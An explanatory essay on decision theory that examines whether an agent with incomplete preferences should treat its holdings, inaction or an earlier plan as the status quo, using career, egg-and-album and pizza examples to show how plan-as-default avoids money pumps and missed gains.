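# Treating an Earlier Plan as the Status Quo Under Incomplete Preferences

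## What are incomplete preferences, and what is the status quo in a sequence of choices?

Standard decision theory assumes that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent. In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), the economist Truman Bewley proposed that such an agent should keep the status quo unless it prefers an alternative, an assumption he called inertia. An agent that makes several choices in a row can apply the same idea by treating the plan it has already adopted as the status quo and following it until it strictly prefers something else.

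A choice of career shows why anyone would want such a rule. The philosopher Joseph Raz described a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither life seems better to her, and they don't seem exactly equal either. Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh extend the example over time in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2025). She chooses music. Later a legal career opens up again, on slightly worse terms than the one she passed over. The difference is too small to make law seem worse to her than music, so she may switch, and she does. Neither choice looks wrong when she makes it, but she now has a worse legal career than she could have had at the start. She could then move to a slightly worse career in music, again without any visible mistake, and pay a small sum to get her original musical career back. She would be where she was after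 her first choice, but with less money.

The same trouble can arise without a series of tempting offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* uses a case from the philosopher John Broome, in which God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. If submission to God and the life of his son are such different values that Abraham cannot weigh them against each other, he may reasonably set out, and at the foot of the mountain he may just as reasonably turn back. But turning back there is worse than never setting out, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son.

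### Gaps, indifference and the souring test

Write X ≿ Y when the agent likes X at least as much as Y. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines the rest from this one relation:

- The agent prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, if X ≿ Y but not Y ≿ X.
- It is indifferent between them, X ∼ Y, if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X.
- It has a preferential gap between them, X ∥ Y, if neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X.

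Preferences are complete if, for every pair of options X and Y, at least one of X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X holds.

So far, a gap and an indifference could have the same practical effect. Gustafsson points out that replacing every indifference in an agent's ordinary preferences with a gap would make the agent no more exploitable. The practical difference appears when one option changes slightly. A souring of an option is a version that is certainly a little worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. A sweetening is defined the same way, except that it is a little better.

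Let A be the original legal career, A− the soured legal career, and B the career in music. If the clarinettist were indifferent between A and B, she would have to prefer B to A−, because she prefers A to A−. If she instead has a gap in her preferences between A and B, she need not prefer B to A−. Here, she has no preference between A− and B, even though she prefers A to A−.

The test also works with improvements. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kay cannot rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month course in oil painting. Adding a seventh day improves the holiday, but she still can't rank it against the course. Ruth Chang named this reasoning the Small Improvement Argument. R. Duncan Luce published an earlier version, about preferences, in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

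A gap can survive small changes to the options, but not all changes. A large enough pay cut would give the clarinettist a preference. Gustafsson cites a case of Robert Aumann's in which someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if the chance of coffee is high, and prefers the lottery if that chance is low. In between, there may be a range of probabilities over which she has no ranking, rather than an exact probability at which she is indifferent. Gustafsson counts a supposed gap as an indifference if any souring would break it. He also assumes that a gap which survives some souring of one option survives some souring of the other.

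On Gustafsson's account, an agent doesn't have a preferential gap between two options just because it hasn't compared them. The gap depends on how it would rank them if it did. Picking an option also doesn't show that the agent prefers it, as Sami Petersen points out in the discussion under his post *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. An agent offered A, a sweetened A+ and B may pick B today and A+ from the same menu tomorrow, so the first pick was no evidence that it prefers B to A+. The set of options the agent is willing to pick is better evidence of its preferences. If one of two acceptable options improves and both remain acceptable, the agent was not indifferent between them.

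Philosophers disagree about whether values can fail to compare. Broome attributes apparent cases to vagueness in words like "better", others attribute them to ignorance, and Chang argues that the options stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par". Little in the career example depends on who is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often treat options as incommensurable because a full comparison would be too taxing, and an agent that does so can go wrong in the same way as one whose options really have no ranking.

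### Two sources of gaps

An agent's preferences can be incomplete because of its values or its beliefs. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls the first indecisiveness in tastes and the second indecisiveness in beliefs, and each has its own model.

An agent with conflicting standards for what matters has several utility functions instead of one. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Suppose that by the clarinettist's worldly standards A scores 10, A− scores 9 and B scores 6, while by her artistic standards B scores 10, A scores 6 and A− scores 5. Both sets of standards rank A above A−, but they differ on how B compares with each of them. If she has a preference only where both sets give the same ranking, her preferences have exactly the gaps in the career example. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative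 Dominance* (2023) describes sets of utility functions as the dominant tradition for representing incomplete preferences. It argues for a theory without Independence, one of the tradition's usual axioms. Independence is roughly the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves their ranking unchanged.

Now suppose that her values are settled but her probabilities are not. A musical career is worth 100 to her if she wins a seat in a good orchestra and 0 if she doesn't, and the legal career is worth 45. If her evidence put the chance of a seat at 0.5, music would have an expected value of 50 and she would prefer it. But her evidence only narrows the chance to between 0.3 and 0.6, so the expected value of music could be anywhere from 30 to 60. The legal career's value of 45 lies inside that range, and it would still do so if the legal career were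 worth only 44.

Bewley's theory deals with gaps of this second kind, which he linked to the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Let P be the set of probability functions the agent takes seriously and u its utility function. Write E_p[u(f)] for the expected utility of an option f under p, that is, the utilities of f's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability under p, and added up. Then the agent has the preference

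f ≻ g if and only if E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(g)] for every p in P.

This is unanimity preference. An agent with conflicting values has one p and a set U of utility functions, and the same inequality must hold for every u in U. If an agent has several of both, the inequality must hold for every pair of p and u.

The formula sets a strict condition for preference and a stricter one for indifference. If f is better than g under most members of the set but ties with it under one, the agent does not strictly prefer f. The agent is indifferent only if f and g tie under every member. The economist Michael Mandler remarks in *Economics without Preferences* that indifference nearly vanishes in models that allow for both it and gaps in preference.

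Unanimity can also yield a preference between two gambles when comparing their outcomes case by case yields none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Caspar Hare in which both gambles depend on the same fair coin. One gives A+ on heads and B+ on tails, where A+ and B+ are slightly sweetened versions of A and B. The other gives B on heads and A on tails. However the coin lands, the agent has a preferential gap between what the two gambles deliver. Yet the average of A+ and B+ exceeds the average of A and B under each of the agent's utility functions, so by unanimity the agent prefers the sweetened gamble, which Hare thinks is the right answer.

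There is some evidence that people's choices fit Bewley's model. In *Revealed Preferences Under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl designed tasks in which some patterns of choice fit Bewley's preferences but not models that assume completeness. About half of their subjects made choices that fit a variant of Bewley's model.

### Plans, and how a sequence goes wrong

An agent with incomplete preferences often has no best option, meaning one it likes at least as much as every other. Under Amartya Sen's weaker standard, maximization, a choice is acceptable if it is undominated, meaning that the agent prefers no available alternative to it. Chang objects that this is too permissive when options are truly incomparable, because she thinks a justified choice needs some positive comparison behind it. Participants in the money-pump debate mostly assume Sen's standard. Mandler adopts it for one-off decisions,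 where he thinks incompleteness does little harm, but he sees a danger in sequences of choices.

A decision tree represents a sequence of choices. The agent picks a branch at each choice node, and the tree may also have chance nodes, where events outside the agent's control determine the branch. A plan specifies a branch for every choice node the agent could reach while following it. The continuation of a plan at a later node is the part the agent has yet to carry out. A plan is undominated if the agent prefers no other available plan to it.

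The career example, cut down to its first two choices, is a tree with two choice nodes and three plans.

| Plan | Result | Acceptable at the start? | Acceptable at the second choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law at once | A | Yes | No longer available |
| Music, then stay | B | Yes | Yes |
| Music, then the lesser legal career | A− | No, because A is better | Yes |

The last row is where she goes wrong. Only A beats A−, and by the second node A has gone.

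A plan is dynamically consistent if an agent who judges it acceptable at the start still judges it acceptable at every later point the plan reaches. "Music, then stay" meets this condition, so the clarinettist can be dynamically consistent and still end up with A−. Her problem is instead that a plan she would have rejected at the start becomes acceptable halfway through.

A money pump is a series of offers through which an agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. For example, someone might offer an agent who starts with A a swap for B, then offer to swap B for A−, a worse version of A, and keep the difference. Gustafsson also requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, since losing to someone who knows more than you is no sign of irrationality.

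A money pump is forcing if it would be irrational for the agent to refuse at every step. It is non-forcing if going along is never irrational but the agent could also rationally refuse at some step. The career pump is non-forcing because she could rationally stop at B. If she did, the other party would have exchanged one career for another and gained nothing, so the pump is a poor way to exploit her. It is still awkward for her, because if every step was rationally permissible, it is hard to say where she went wrong. Gustafsson then constructs a forcing pump using further assumptions about foresight.

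How well an agent does in a decision tree depends on how it chooses as well as on what it prefers. A myopic agent judges each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make. A naive agent takes the first step of a plan it judges acceptable now, without considering whether it will follow that plan later. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices, usually by reasoning backwards from the end of the tree (backward induction), and takes them into account when choosing now. A resolute agent carries out the plan it has adopted even where it would have chosen differently without the plan.

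### Three things the status quo could be

Under the inertia rule, an agent with a gap in its preferences keeps the status quo unless it strictly prefers some alternative. In Bewley's formulation, the agent accepts an alternative only if it prefers it to the status quo, which leaves open whether the agent must switch when it does prefer something else. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) uses a stronger condition, under which the agent chooses the alternative if and only if it prefers it to the default. Neither formulation determines which alternative to take when the agent prefers two of them to the status quo but has a gap between them.

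On either version, preferences and a list of options are not enough to determine a choice. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) makes this explicit with a choice function that takes a menu M and a status quo h, and returns either something on the menu or h. Suppose the menu contains B and A−, between which the clarinettist has a gap. Inertia selects B if B is the status quo, and A− if A− is. The choice therefore depends on h, which inertia does not determine. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), who also work with reference-dependent choice functions, note that the reference point has several natural interpretations, including one for consecutive choices.

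Three candidates for the status quo matter in a sequence of choices, and a variation on the career example distinguishes them. Suppose the clarinettist joined an orchestra, planning to play for five years and then take up a reserved place at a law school. The five years are over. The orchestra offers to renew her contract, and the law school offers her the place. If she accepts neither, she moves automatically to a teaching post at the orchestra's academy. She has a gap between any two of these futures.

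If the default is her current holding, the status quo is her orchestra seat, and she renews. If the default is inaction, the status quo is whatever follows from declining each offer, so she becomes a teacher. If the default is her plan, the status quo is the rest of the plan she adopted, so she goes to law school. She chooses differently in each case, even though her preferences and options are the same.

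The differences are easy to miss in simpler problems, because an agent that declines a trade usually keeps what it owns, and often planned to. Mandler recommends refusing to switch to any option one cannot compare with the status quo, as the simplest protection in a sequence of decisions. He argues that familiar "biases", such as the endowment effect (valuing a thing more because one owns it), are sound policy for agents with incomplete preferences. Toby Handfield likewise proposes maintaining the status quo as a reasonable heuristic for avoiding suboptimal choices among goods of incommensurate value. An agent could follow such advice without ever having made a plan.

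Plan as default needs a plan, and it can be put as a rule for any node n that the agent reaches while following a plan π:

At n, leave π for another available plan σ only if you strictly prefer σ, at n, to what remains of π.

The agent compares only continuations, so steps already taken and options already lost carry no weight. The past only determines which continuation is the default. The agent follows its plan unless, at n, it strictly prefers another continuation. New information can create such a preference.

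Gustafsson calls this the Conservative Approach and credits it to Wlodek Rabinowicz. It is a mild form of resolute choice, one of six he distinguishes, because a conservative agent never has to act against a preference it has at the time. An agent following the form he calls Counter-Preferential sticks to its plan even when, all things considered, it prefers to deviate.

If the clarinettist chose music with the plan of staying, the rule keeps her from switching to A−, the lesser legal career. At the second node she doesn't strictly prefer A− to the rest of her plan, so she stays and ends up with B. The rule doesn't help with her first choice, because she has not yet adopted a plan. It also doesn't help if she starts with a bad plan. If she had set out intending to switch later, switching to A− would be her default, and she would go through with it because she doesn't prefer B to A−. To avoid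 the loss, she has to adopt an undominated plan first and then treat it as the default.

Those two clarinettists, one planning to stay and the other planning to switch, reach the second node with the same preferences and the same two options, but the rule directs them to do different things. That conflicts with separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. Gustafsson points out that an agent that merely happens to follow its plans across gaps doesn't violate separability, because neither option at that node is irrational. The conflict arises when rationality requires the agent to keep to its plan, so that the clarinettist who planned to stay would be irrational to switch.

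## What did Bewley's inertia rule take as the status quo?

Bewley added inertia because unanimity preference lets an agent make a series of trades that adds up to a loss. Suppose an investor who cares only about expected money can pay 45 for a stake in a new venture. The stake will be worth 100 if the venture succeeds and nothing if it fails. Her evidence only narrows the chance of success to between 0.3 and 0.6, so the stake's expected value is between 30 and 60. That leaves a preferential gap between the stake and 45 in cash, so she may buy. If someone then offers her 44 for the stake, there is a gap again, so she may sell, which would leave her with 1 less than she started with. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000), gives this kind of inconsistency between successive decisions as Bewley's reason for assuming inertia.

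If cash is her status quo, inertia stops her from buying the stake at 45. She would buy it only below 30, because only then is it worth more than the cash under every probability she takes seriously. If she already owned the stake, she would sell it only for more than 60.

Bewley could have avoided the problem by keeping completeness. In a rival model by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, the agent ranks each option by its lowest expected utility across the set of probability functions. The stake's lowest value is 30, so the investor prefers 45 in cash to it, and also 44, whatever she owns at the start. Her preferences have no gaps, so she needs no status quo. But she would sell a stake she already owned for 31, although its expected value could be as high as 60. An agent that compares options under the whole range of probabilities can't reduce each option to a single number, so something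 other than its preferences has to settle the choices they leave open.

In his summary of the theory, Bewley assumes that there is a status quo but doesn't specify whether it is what a person owns, what she is doing or what she planned to do. In the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), his central problem is to make the inertia assumption precise and defend its rationality, and he presents three versions of it. The assumption needs a defense because the agent's preferences don't imply it.

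The danger of losing sequences is a reason to have some default, but it doesn't determine which one. Suppose the investor had planned to buy the stake and hold it. She avoids the loss whether her default is her holdings or her plan, since in the first case she keeps her cash and in the second she buys the stake and then turns down the offer of 44.

Later economists have defined the status quo differently. In models of markets, it is normally the trader's endowment. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, attributes a common rule to Bewley and Mandler only for problems that come with a status quo. In a later model, Gerasimou (2015) distinguishes keeping a particular option from putting off the choice, which are easy to confuse when the agent does nothing in both cases.

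For consecutive choices, Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, suggest using the option the agent selected at the previous stage as the reference point, if that option is still feasible. They require the new choice to be at least as good as the reference point, so the agent may switch to an option it is indifferent to, but not to one that its preferences don't rank against the reference point. The reference point is the object the agent last selected or, if it selected a plan, whatever remains of that plan.

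### Programs as the things chosen

Bewley introduces plans in the sequel, *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems* (1987), which applies the theory to decisions spread over time. The agent compares whole plans, which Bewley calls programs, and a program is maximal if no other program dominates it.

The usual method for finding a best program is dynamic programming, a form of backward induction that gives each situation the value of its best continuation. With a set P of probability functions, a continuation has a different value under each member of P, and often none is best. Bewley developed an analogue that he called maxmin programming. The definition of maximality suggests where the name comes from. Using the notation for expected utility introduced earlier, a program f is maximal if and only if

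max over g of [ min over p in P of ( E_p[u(g)] − E_p[u(f)] ) ] = 0.

The rule compares f with each rival program g under the probability function least favorable to switching from f to g. If g is better than f under that function, it is better under all the others too, and the agent prefers g. Switching from f to itself gains 0, so f is maximal when no rival's minimum gain is above 0. For the investor, switching from the stake to 45 in cash could gain her as much as 15 or cost her as much as 15. The minimum gain is −15, so holding the stake is maximal. If the cash offer were 65, the minimum gain would be 5, and holding the stake would no longer be maximal.

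Bewley also showed that an agent may not need detailed contingent planning to achieve a maximal program. In certain circumstances, a finite calculation in each period is enough, and it ignores distant future states and could also ignore unlikely contingencies. Such an agent would behave much like a satisficer, someone who looks for a good enough option instead of the best one.

A rough calculation could be enough for the investor. Holding the stake is maximal against any cash offer up to 60, so she doesn't need to know whether an offer is worth 44 or 46. She would need to be more careful if her alternative were another stake in the same venture with a slightly lower fee. That stake is better under every probability function, however small the difference, so overlooking the lower fee could lead her to a program that isn't maximal.

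Although the sequel makes it natural to treat a program as the status quo, maximality alone doesn't keep an agent to its program. If the investor picks any undominated continuation afresh each period, she can buy at 45 and then sell at 44, much as the clarinettist could drift into the lesser legal career. An agent that calculates one period at a time needs a way to respect its earlier choices, and inertia is one. If the agent also skips detailed planning, as Bewley allows, it will sometimes reach a situation its plan didn't cover and have no default there.

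### Choices that go in a circle without doing harm

Mandler's work is mostly about holdings. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can choose intransitively without leaving itself open to manipulation. The clarinettist's careers show how. Recall that she prefers the original legal career A to the lesser one A−, and has a gap between the musical career B and each of them. If her default is whatever she holds, then:

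- holding B and offered A, she keeps B;
- holding A− and offered B, she keeps A−;
- holding A− and offered A, she takes A.

A money pump can't exploit her, even though her choices look cyclic. An observer who recorded only what she picked would conclude that she ranks B over A, A over A−, and A− over B. Cyclic preferences are the classic target of a money pump, but to get her from A to A−, a trader would have to take her through B, and she won't give up A for B.

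Economists use "preference" both for an agent's judgments about its own welfare and for what it chooses, and the case for the standard axioms depends on which they mean. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, a chapter of *Economics without Preferences*, argues that self-interest doesn't require both completeness and transitivity under either meaning. Judgments about welfare can be incomplete, and sequences of choices can be intransitive, and in both cases keeping the status quo protects the agent. An agent that switched at random between options it can't compare would lack this protection. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, uses this to tell incomparability from indifference. An agent can trade back and forth between options it is indifferent between without ever reaching an inferior outcome, but trading between incomparable options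 can lead to one. Behavior in a single choice can't distinguish the two.

Behavioral economists usually explain people's attachment to what they own by letting their preferences change with their endowments. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this turns one person into a different agent for every endowment. The investor with cash and the investor with a stake would then have separate preferences, and nobody could determine whether a trade between the two positions made her better off. Many claims about her preferences would also become untestable. If her preferences are instead incomplete, a single unchanging set of them can explain why she refuses to buy at 45 and refuses to sell at 44. Both refusals are then consistent with self-interest, so Mandler sees no reason for the habit of keeping the status quo to disappear.

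The investor's two price limits, 30 for buying and 60 for selling, are an example of the endowment effect, which economists have often observed. People demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, would also produce this effect, so the effect alone doesn't favor Mandler's explanation. *Choices without preferences*, an article in *Psychological Review*, develops his side of the dispute by separating the evaluation of options from the implementation of a choice. On this view, the endowment effect comes from people's conservatism in implementing incomplete preferences, not from loss aversion. The article extends this explanation to the sunk cost effect, in which people continue with something because of what they have already put into it. This brings the explanation closer to plans, since people in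 such cases often stick with a course of action.

### How far the protection extends

In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield summarizes Mandler's result as a guarantee that, in a broad class of choice problems, an agent that maintains the status quo avoids suboptimal outcomes. In the simplest of these problems, offers come one at a time, the agent's earlier answers don't affect which offers come later, and its preferences are transitive and stay the same. The agent accepts an offer if and only if it prefers the offer to what it holds.

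Suppose the agent turned down an offer y while holding x, and holds z at the end. Every trade after x was to something it preferred, so z is either x itself or something it prefers to x. If it preferred y to z, it would also have preferred y to x and accepted y, so it doesn't prefer y to z. It also doesn't prefer anything it accepted and later traded away, because it prefers z to all of those things. The agent therefore ends with an option that is undominated among everything it could have had, without having looked ahead.

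Handfield uses this heuristic to answer a puzzle from the philosopher Larry Temkin. In the puzzle, twelve painful experiences range from a month of excruciating torture to many years of a mosquito bite. Each is a little milder than the one before it but lasts so much longer that it seems worse overall. Yet the mosquito bite seems better than the torture. These judgments form a circle, so someone who acted on them would pay for one small improvement after another and end up where he began. Temkin considers giving up the transitivity of "better than".

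Handfield instead imagines a subject, S, who agrees with most of the comparisons but is unsure about two. Asked to swap a very long migraine for a shorter but still very long flu, S keeps the migraine. If he starts with the flu, he keeps that. A small bonus doesn't change his choice in either case. Given a free choice among all twelve options, he picks one of two more or less arbitrarily and then won't trade it for the other. Handfield attributes this to gaps in S's preferences at these points, and to S keeping the status quo when he meets one.

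S's ranking must have at least two gaps. If the migraine and the flu were the only neighbors he couldn't rank, he would think the migraine better than the mosquito bite, the mosquito bite better than the torture, and the torture better than the flu. He would then have to prefer the migraine to the flu by transitivity, so his refusal to rank them would be a mistake.

S is a character in a thought experiment, so his behavior isn't evidence about real people, and Handfield claims only that S doesn't look irrational. Where S ends up depends on where he starts. If he started with the mosquito bite, he would trade up to the migraine and stop, but if he started with the flu, he would never reach the migraine. Handfield also notes that the heuristic might need a different defense if apparent gaps come from vagueness and there is a best option that nobody can identify. S would then be unsure which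 option is best, and staying put might not be the right response.

S also faces unusually simple choices. In Handfield's imagined experiment, he doesn't know which offer will be his last, and he doesn't believe that his answers affect later offers. If his answers do affect later offers, the argument for the guarantee fails. Suppose the clarinettist's orchestra makes her two offers. The first is well-paid recording work, which would add 3 to the value of her career by her worldly standards and subtract 1 by her artistic ones. The second is an unpaid chamber series, which would subtract 1 by her worldly standards and add 3 by her artistic ones. She has a preference gap between her current contract and each offer alone, so she turns down both. If the values are additive, accepting both would have made her better off by 2 on each standard.

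She could never trade her current contract for the combination in one step. The combination would have become available only after she accepted the recording work, which she had to refuse under holding as default. Many ordinary decisions have this structure, because what a person can get next often depends on what she took last. An unranked trade can even be the only way to get a sweetened version of what the agent already has.

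Handfield distinguishes local maximization, in which an agent considers only the options available now, from global maximization, in which the agent aims at an undominated outcome of the whole series. He recommends status quo maintenance because it gives an agent with only local information some of the benefits of the global approach. If the clarinettist knows in advance that both offers are coming, she has more than local information. "Accept both" is then an undominated plan, and she prefers it to keeping her contract as it is. With that plan as her default, she accepts the recording work and then the chamber series, because at each step she prefers no other continuation to the plan.

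## Does a plan used as the default stop money pumps that are known in advance?

Plan as default stops money pumps in a tree that the agent knows in advance, provided the agent starts with an undominated plan and its preferences stay the same. Holding as default gives weaker protection. It keeps the agent from trading down, but it can also prevent the agent from trading up, as it did with the clarinettist's two orchestra offers. Two trees with only two choices each show the difference.

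### Two trees and three defaults

*There are no coherence theorems* (Elliott Thornley, 2023) describes an agent with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Call the egg A, the egg minus a dollar A−, the egg plus a dollar A+, and the album B. The agent prefers A+ to A and A to A−, but she has a gap between B and each version of A. Suppose she owns the egg, and a dealer who has the album tells her in advance exactly what he will offer.

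The souring tree, which Gustafsson credits to Ruth Chang, has the same shape as the clarinettist's first two choices. The owner can keep the egg, in which case the dealer leaves, or swap it for the album. If she swaps, he offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. As before, only the plan that ends with A− is dominated.

The sweetening tree differs only in the last offer, where the dealer returns the egg and adds a dollar. Her plans end with A, B and A+. This time keeping the egg is the dominated plan, because she prefers A+ to A.

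At each node, an owner with no default compares the two items in front of her, and if she prefers neither, she may pick either. In the souring tree she may end with A−, as the clarinettist ended with the lesser legal career. In the sweetening tree she may keep the egg at the first node and miss the extra dollar.

If her default is what she holds, she keeps the egg at the first node of both trees, because she doesn't prefer the album to it. This does no harm in the souring tree, but in the sweetening tree she ends with A when she could have had A+.

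If her default is her plan, she starts by picking an undominated plan. In the souring tree, she may plan to keep the egg, and she then keeps it. She may instead plan to swap once and stop, and she then keeps the album, like the clarinettist who planned to stay in music. In the sweetening tree, she may plan to swap twice. She gives up the egg at the first node because her plan leads to A+, and she prefers nothing else to A+. At the second node she doesn't prefer B to A+, so she makes the second swap. If she had planned to stop at the album, she would have ended with B, which isn't a loss by her own standards because she doesn't prefer A+ to B.

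Treating inaction as the default gives the same results as treating holding as the default if each swap needs her consent. But if the dealer's contract puts each swap through unless she objects, and she compares only the two items at each node, she never objects, because she never prefers the item she has. She then ends with A− in the souring tree and A+ in the sweetening tree. The dealer can change what she gets by rewording the contract, although her preferences and possible outcomes stay the same.

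| Rule | Souring tree | Sweetening tree |
|---|---|---|
| No default | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| Holding as default | A | A |
| Inaction as default, swaps need consent | A | A |
| Inaction as default, swaps go through unless she objects | A− | A+ |
| Plan as default, starting from an undominated plan | A or B | A+ or B |

The results to avoid are A− in the souring tree and A in the sweetening tree. Only the last row avoids both.

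Some people put off choices even when the inertia rule wouldn't require it. In *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias*, Gerasimou (2015) models an agent that owns nothing relevant and picks nothing when it can't rank any two of the options. Offered the egg or the album for free, this agent would put off the choice even if it preferred each item to nothing, in which case the inertia rule would let it take either one. Gerasimou reports that people deferred choices like this one at rates of 20% to 45% in the experiments he cites, most of which used hypothetical questions.

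### Thornley's objection to holding as default

The sweetening tree comes from Thornley's objection to a rule from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth 2019) treats a missing preference as a preference for keeping what one has. Wentworth's example is an agent that won't trade pepperoni pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. He compares it to a committee that changes pizzas only when every member agrees, and argues that such a committee doesn't throw away resources. Thornley agrees that the rule protects an agent in the souring tree, but objects that in the sweetening tree it leaves the agent with A when it could have had A+.

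Wentworth has since withdrawn the claim that such preferences are harmless. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine sharing a pizza over which each of them has a veto. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom. But if they have a mushroom pizza and the next offer is anchovy, John vetoes the swap, so they can't get to pepperoni through anchovy. In their version, the offers are random, and they propose a contract that fills in the missing preferences. If they know that anchovy will come first and pepperoni second, they don't need the contract. They can plan to make both swaps and treat that plan as the default. Once they have the anchovy pizza, David would like to keep it, but leaving the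 plan takes both votes and John refuses, so they swap it for pepperoni.

How much the objection matters depends on whether passing up a gain is as bad as taking a loss. The dealer makes no money in the sweetening tree, so it isn't a money pump in the strict sense. Gustafsson counts only exploitation as a sign of irrationality. He imagines an endless series of offers, from A to A+, then from A+ to something better still. The agent can stop at any point, but if it never stops, it must return all its gains and pay a bit extra. Wherever it stops, one more step would have been better, so even an agent with complete preferences has to pass up a sure gain. That is a good reason not to condemn every missed gain, but it doesn't apply to the sweetening tree, which has a last offer and where the owner has a plan that gets her A+. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* sets the higher standard that an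 agent should neither accept sure losses nor forgo sure gains.

Unlike plan as default, holding as default guarantees that the owner ends with something she likes at least as much as her original egg. This is the guarantee behind Bossert and Suzumura's rule, and game theorists call it individual rationality when the reference point is the status quo. Plan as default may leave her with the album, which she can't rank against the egg. If she wants both guarantees, she can consider only undominated plans that end with something at least as good as the egg. She would then keep the egg in the souring tree and swap twice in the sweetening tree.

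Looking further ahead doesn't repair holding as default. Suppose the owner still treats what she owns as the status quo but compares it with whole continuations instead of single items. At the first node of the sweetening tree, she sees that two swaps lead to A+, which she prefers to A, so she gives up the egg. But now she owns the album, which becomes her default. She doesn't prefer A+ to the album, so she doesn't make the second swap.

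In this tree, stopping at B does no harm. But suppose the dealer also offers her the album plus a dollar at the first node. She can't rank that against the egg or A+, so she turns it down and sets out for A+. She then stops at B and gets the album without the dollar, which is worse than the offer she turned down. With her plan as the default, she would have gone on to A+.

### Why an agent never leaves an undominated plan

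The result holds in any known tree with finitely many plans and no chance nodes. Each plan then leads to one certain outcome, and the agent ranks plans by their outcomes. Let π be an undominated plan, and assume the agent's preferences are transitive and don't change.

Suppose that at some node n on π, the agent strictly prefers another continuation σ to the rest of π. The agent could have adopted the combined plan "follow π as far as n, then follow σ" at the start, because π leads to n and σ is available there. The combined plan has the same outcome as σ, and π has the same outcome as the rest of π. Since the agent's preferences haven't changed, it already strictly preferred the combined plan to π at the start. So π was dominated, which contradicts the assumption.

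So the agent never strictly prefers to leave π, and it ends with π's outcome. Because π was undominated at the start, the agent doesn't prefer any other outcome in the tree to the one it gets. This rules out both sure losses and missed gains.

The inertia rule lets an agent leave its plan for something it strictly prefers, but under these conditions the agent never does. It therefore behaves exactly like an agent that would follow its plan even against its own preferences. The two agents can behave differently only when one of the conditions fails.

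The contradiction doesn't itself depend on transitivity, but transitivity helps ensure that the agent has an undominated plan to adopt. Gustafsson opens his book with someone who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. If a tree leads only to these three jobs, every plan is dominated, so the rule leaves the agent no plan to adopt. Transitive preferences can't form such a circle, so if there are finitely many plans, at least one is undominated. If there are infinitely many, there may be no undominated plan. In the endless series of offers, every plan to stop is worse than the plan to stop one step later, and never stopping is worse still.

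*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* contains a formal counterpart to this result that replaces transitivity with the weaker condition that no cycle of preferences and indifferences contains a strict preference. Petersen proves the result for an agent that reconsiders its plan at every node using his rule, dynamic strong maximality. He calls the result unsurprising where there is no uncertainty. He omits the proofs for resolute agents because, by construction, they never carry out a plan that was suboptimal from an earlier point of view.

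### What happens when a condition fails

If the dealer had kept his second offer secret, the owner couldn't have compared plans that included it. She might have planned to keep the egg and missed A+. Thornley, like Gustafsson, sets such cases aside. Unforeseen offers also raise the problem of when to give up an old plan.

The rule can fail when the owner's preferences change, even if she foresees every offer. Suppose that in the souring tree she plans to swap once and keep the album. When she gets it, the photographs bore her, and she now prefers the egg, even minus a dollar. The inertia rule allows her to leave her plan, and she ends with A−, although she preferred A to A− all along. No rule can get her A by the second node, and a stubborn agent would be stuck with the album, which she now likes even less than A−.

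The third condition is that the initial plan is undominated. Suppose the owner arrives at the first node of the souring tree intending to swap twice, perhaps because she never compared her plans. Her plan leads to A−, and she prefers keeping the egg, so the rule allows her to change plans. The stronger version of inertia, which has the agent switch whenever it prefers something to the default, requires her to change. But if she doesn't compare her plans until the second node, it is too late to correct the mistake, as it was for the clarinettist who set out intending to switch careers.

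An agent that treats its plan as the default should therefore check whether the plan is dominated before taking the first step, while every alternative is still available. If its preferences are transitive and there are finitely many plans, then for any dominated plan there is an undominated one that it prefers, so it can switch directly to that one.

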